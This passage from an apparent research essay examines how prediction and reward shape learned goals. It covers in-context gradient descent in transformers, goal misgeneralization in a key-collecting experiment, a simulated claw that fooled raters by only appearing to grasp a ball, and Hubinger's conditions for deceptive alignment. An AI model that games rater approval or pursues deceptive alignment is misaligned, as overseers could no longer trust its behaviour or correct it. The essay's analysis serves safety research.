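Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the trained network improves its estimate by gradient descent on this error while it reads the sequence, without changing its weights. Take the sequence 8, 4, 2, where the rule is to multiply by 0.5. Starting from $\Phi = 0$, one gradient step of size 0.01 gives $\Phi = 0.4$, so the network would predict 0.8 as the next number. Another step gives $\Phi = 0.48$ and a prediction of 0.96, close to the right answer of 1.

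They proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out such a step exactly if each position in the network holds both the current item and the previous one. The input supplies only the current item, but in trained transformers with seven attention layers, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Training had therefore produced the arrangement the theory requires. They conclude that the trained networks learn by gradient descent on an internal objective, and that the same mechanism lets them learn new tasks from examples in their input.

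This undercuts the premise that only reward selects for learned optimization. Training selected only for better predictions, and an internal learning procedure improved them. It also supports Demski in another disagreement with Byrnes. Demski thought networks trained on enough variety would almost inevitably learn how to learn, while Byrnes expected a capable agent to need continuing weight updates.

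Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for any optimization process that a network acquires in training. The one they describe is a borderline case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it adjusts a guess using prediction errors but doesn't list several guesses and pick the best. It is also close to what Byrnes considered harmless, because it optimizes a guess about a sequence, whereas the safety worry is about optimizing actions. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, and they don't show that a large language model contains a planner.

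A network might learn more than this from text written by people. Such text contains arguments, chess commentaries and descriptions of plans, and predicting it well could require a procedure that resembles human planning. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized this about any training data that people generate. If they are right, pretraining builds some of the search procedure as well as the world model, and reward might need only to connect that procedure to the model's own choices.

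### Which concept becomes the objective

Ngo and colleagues say a policy has internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, which tries out action sequences in a learned transition model and scores them with a learned reward model. If the reward model represents outcomes robustly, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far networks without separate transition and reward models plan towards their own goals.

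Ngo wrote in an earlier essay, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, that reward shapes a policy's goals but that those goals ultimately depend on the policy's internal representations. Separate origins matter most for the objective here, because prediction determines which concepts are available and reward selects among them.

Selecting a concept as the agent's objective takes little information, but a sparse reward may not supply enough. Picking one of 100,000 concepts takes 16.6 bits. If the rewards so far have supplied 10 bits, about 98 concepts still fit them. More training can't distinguish two concepts that always occur together, like "door" and "red thing" in the mazes with only red doors. A richer world model adds more candidates, so it can make the objective harder to determine while making the agent more capable.

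Experiments support the claim that when two goals go together in training, agents can learn the wrong one. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Training had more boxes than keys. When the test had more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they could no longer use. Their behaviour followed the wrong goal, but the experiment doesn't show that they represented that goal internally or searched for ways to reach it.

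Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, a more accurate transition model makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it wrongly believes that cleaning makes dirt disappear. If its world model improves, it will stop cleaning, even though its objective hasn't changed. When prediction and reward train different parts of an agent, its world model can improve in this way without any new reward.

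Pretraining also changes when a network learns about its own training. Hubinger and colleagues mostly imagine a mesa-optimizer that has an objective first and finds out later what training rewards. A language model may read about reinforcement learning, human raters and AI companies before it receives any reward. Ngo and colleagues use "situational awareness" to mean the ability to apply such knowledge to one's own circumstances. They asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 difficult questions about topics such as its architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. That is good evidence that prediction can supply the knowledge, though answering them doesn't show that a model uses this knowledge when it chooses actions.

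This could help or hurt alignment. If a network already has a concept of what its designers want, reward can point to that concept from the start, as corrigible alignment requires. But the network also has similar concepts, such as what a rater will approve of. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, people rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, and the policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters' rewards fitted "looks like a grasp" better than "grasps the ball", so they would have pushed a network with both concepts toward the wrong one.

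Knowledge of the training process also meets one of the three conditions for deceptive alignment, and knowing that training normally ends could help meet another. The remaining condition is an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, which prediction doesn't obviously supply. Hubinger and colleagues think the most likely source is a training setup that requires such an objective, for example one where an agent's actions affect later episodes. A reward at the end of a single long episode favours planning over that episode, but it doesn't favour an objective that extends past the episode's end.
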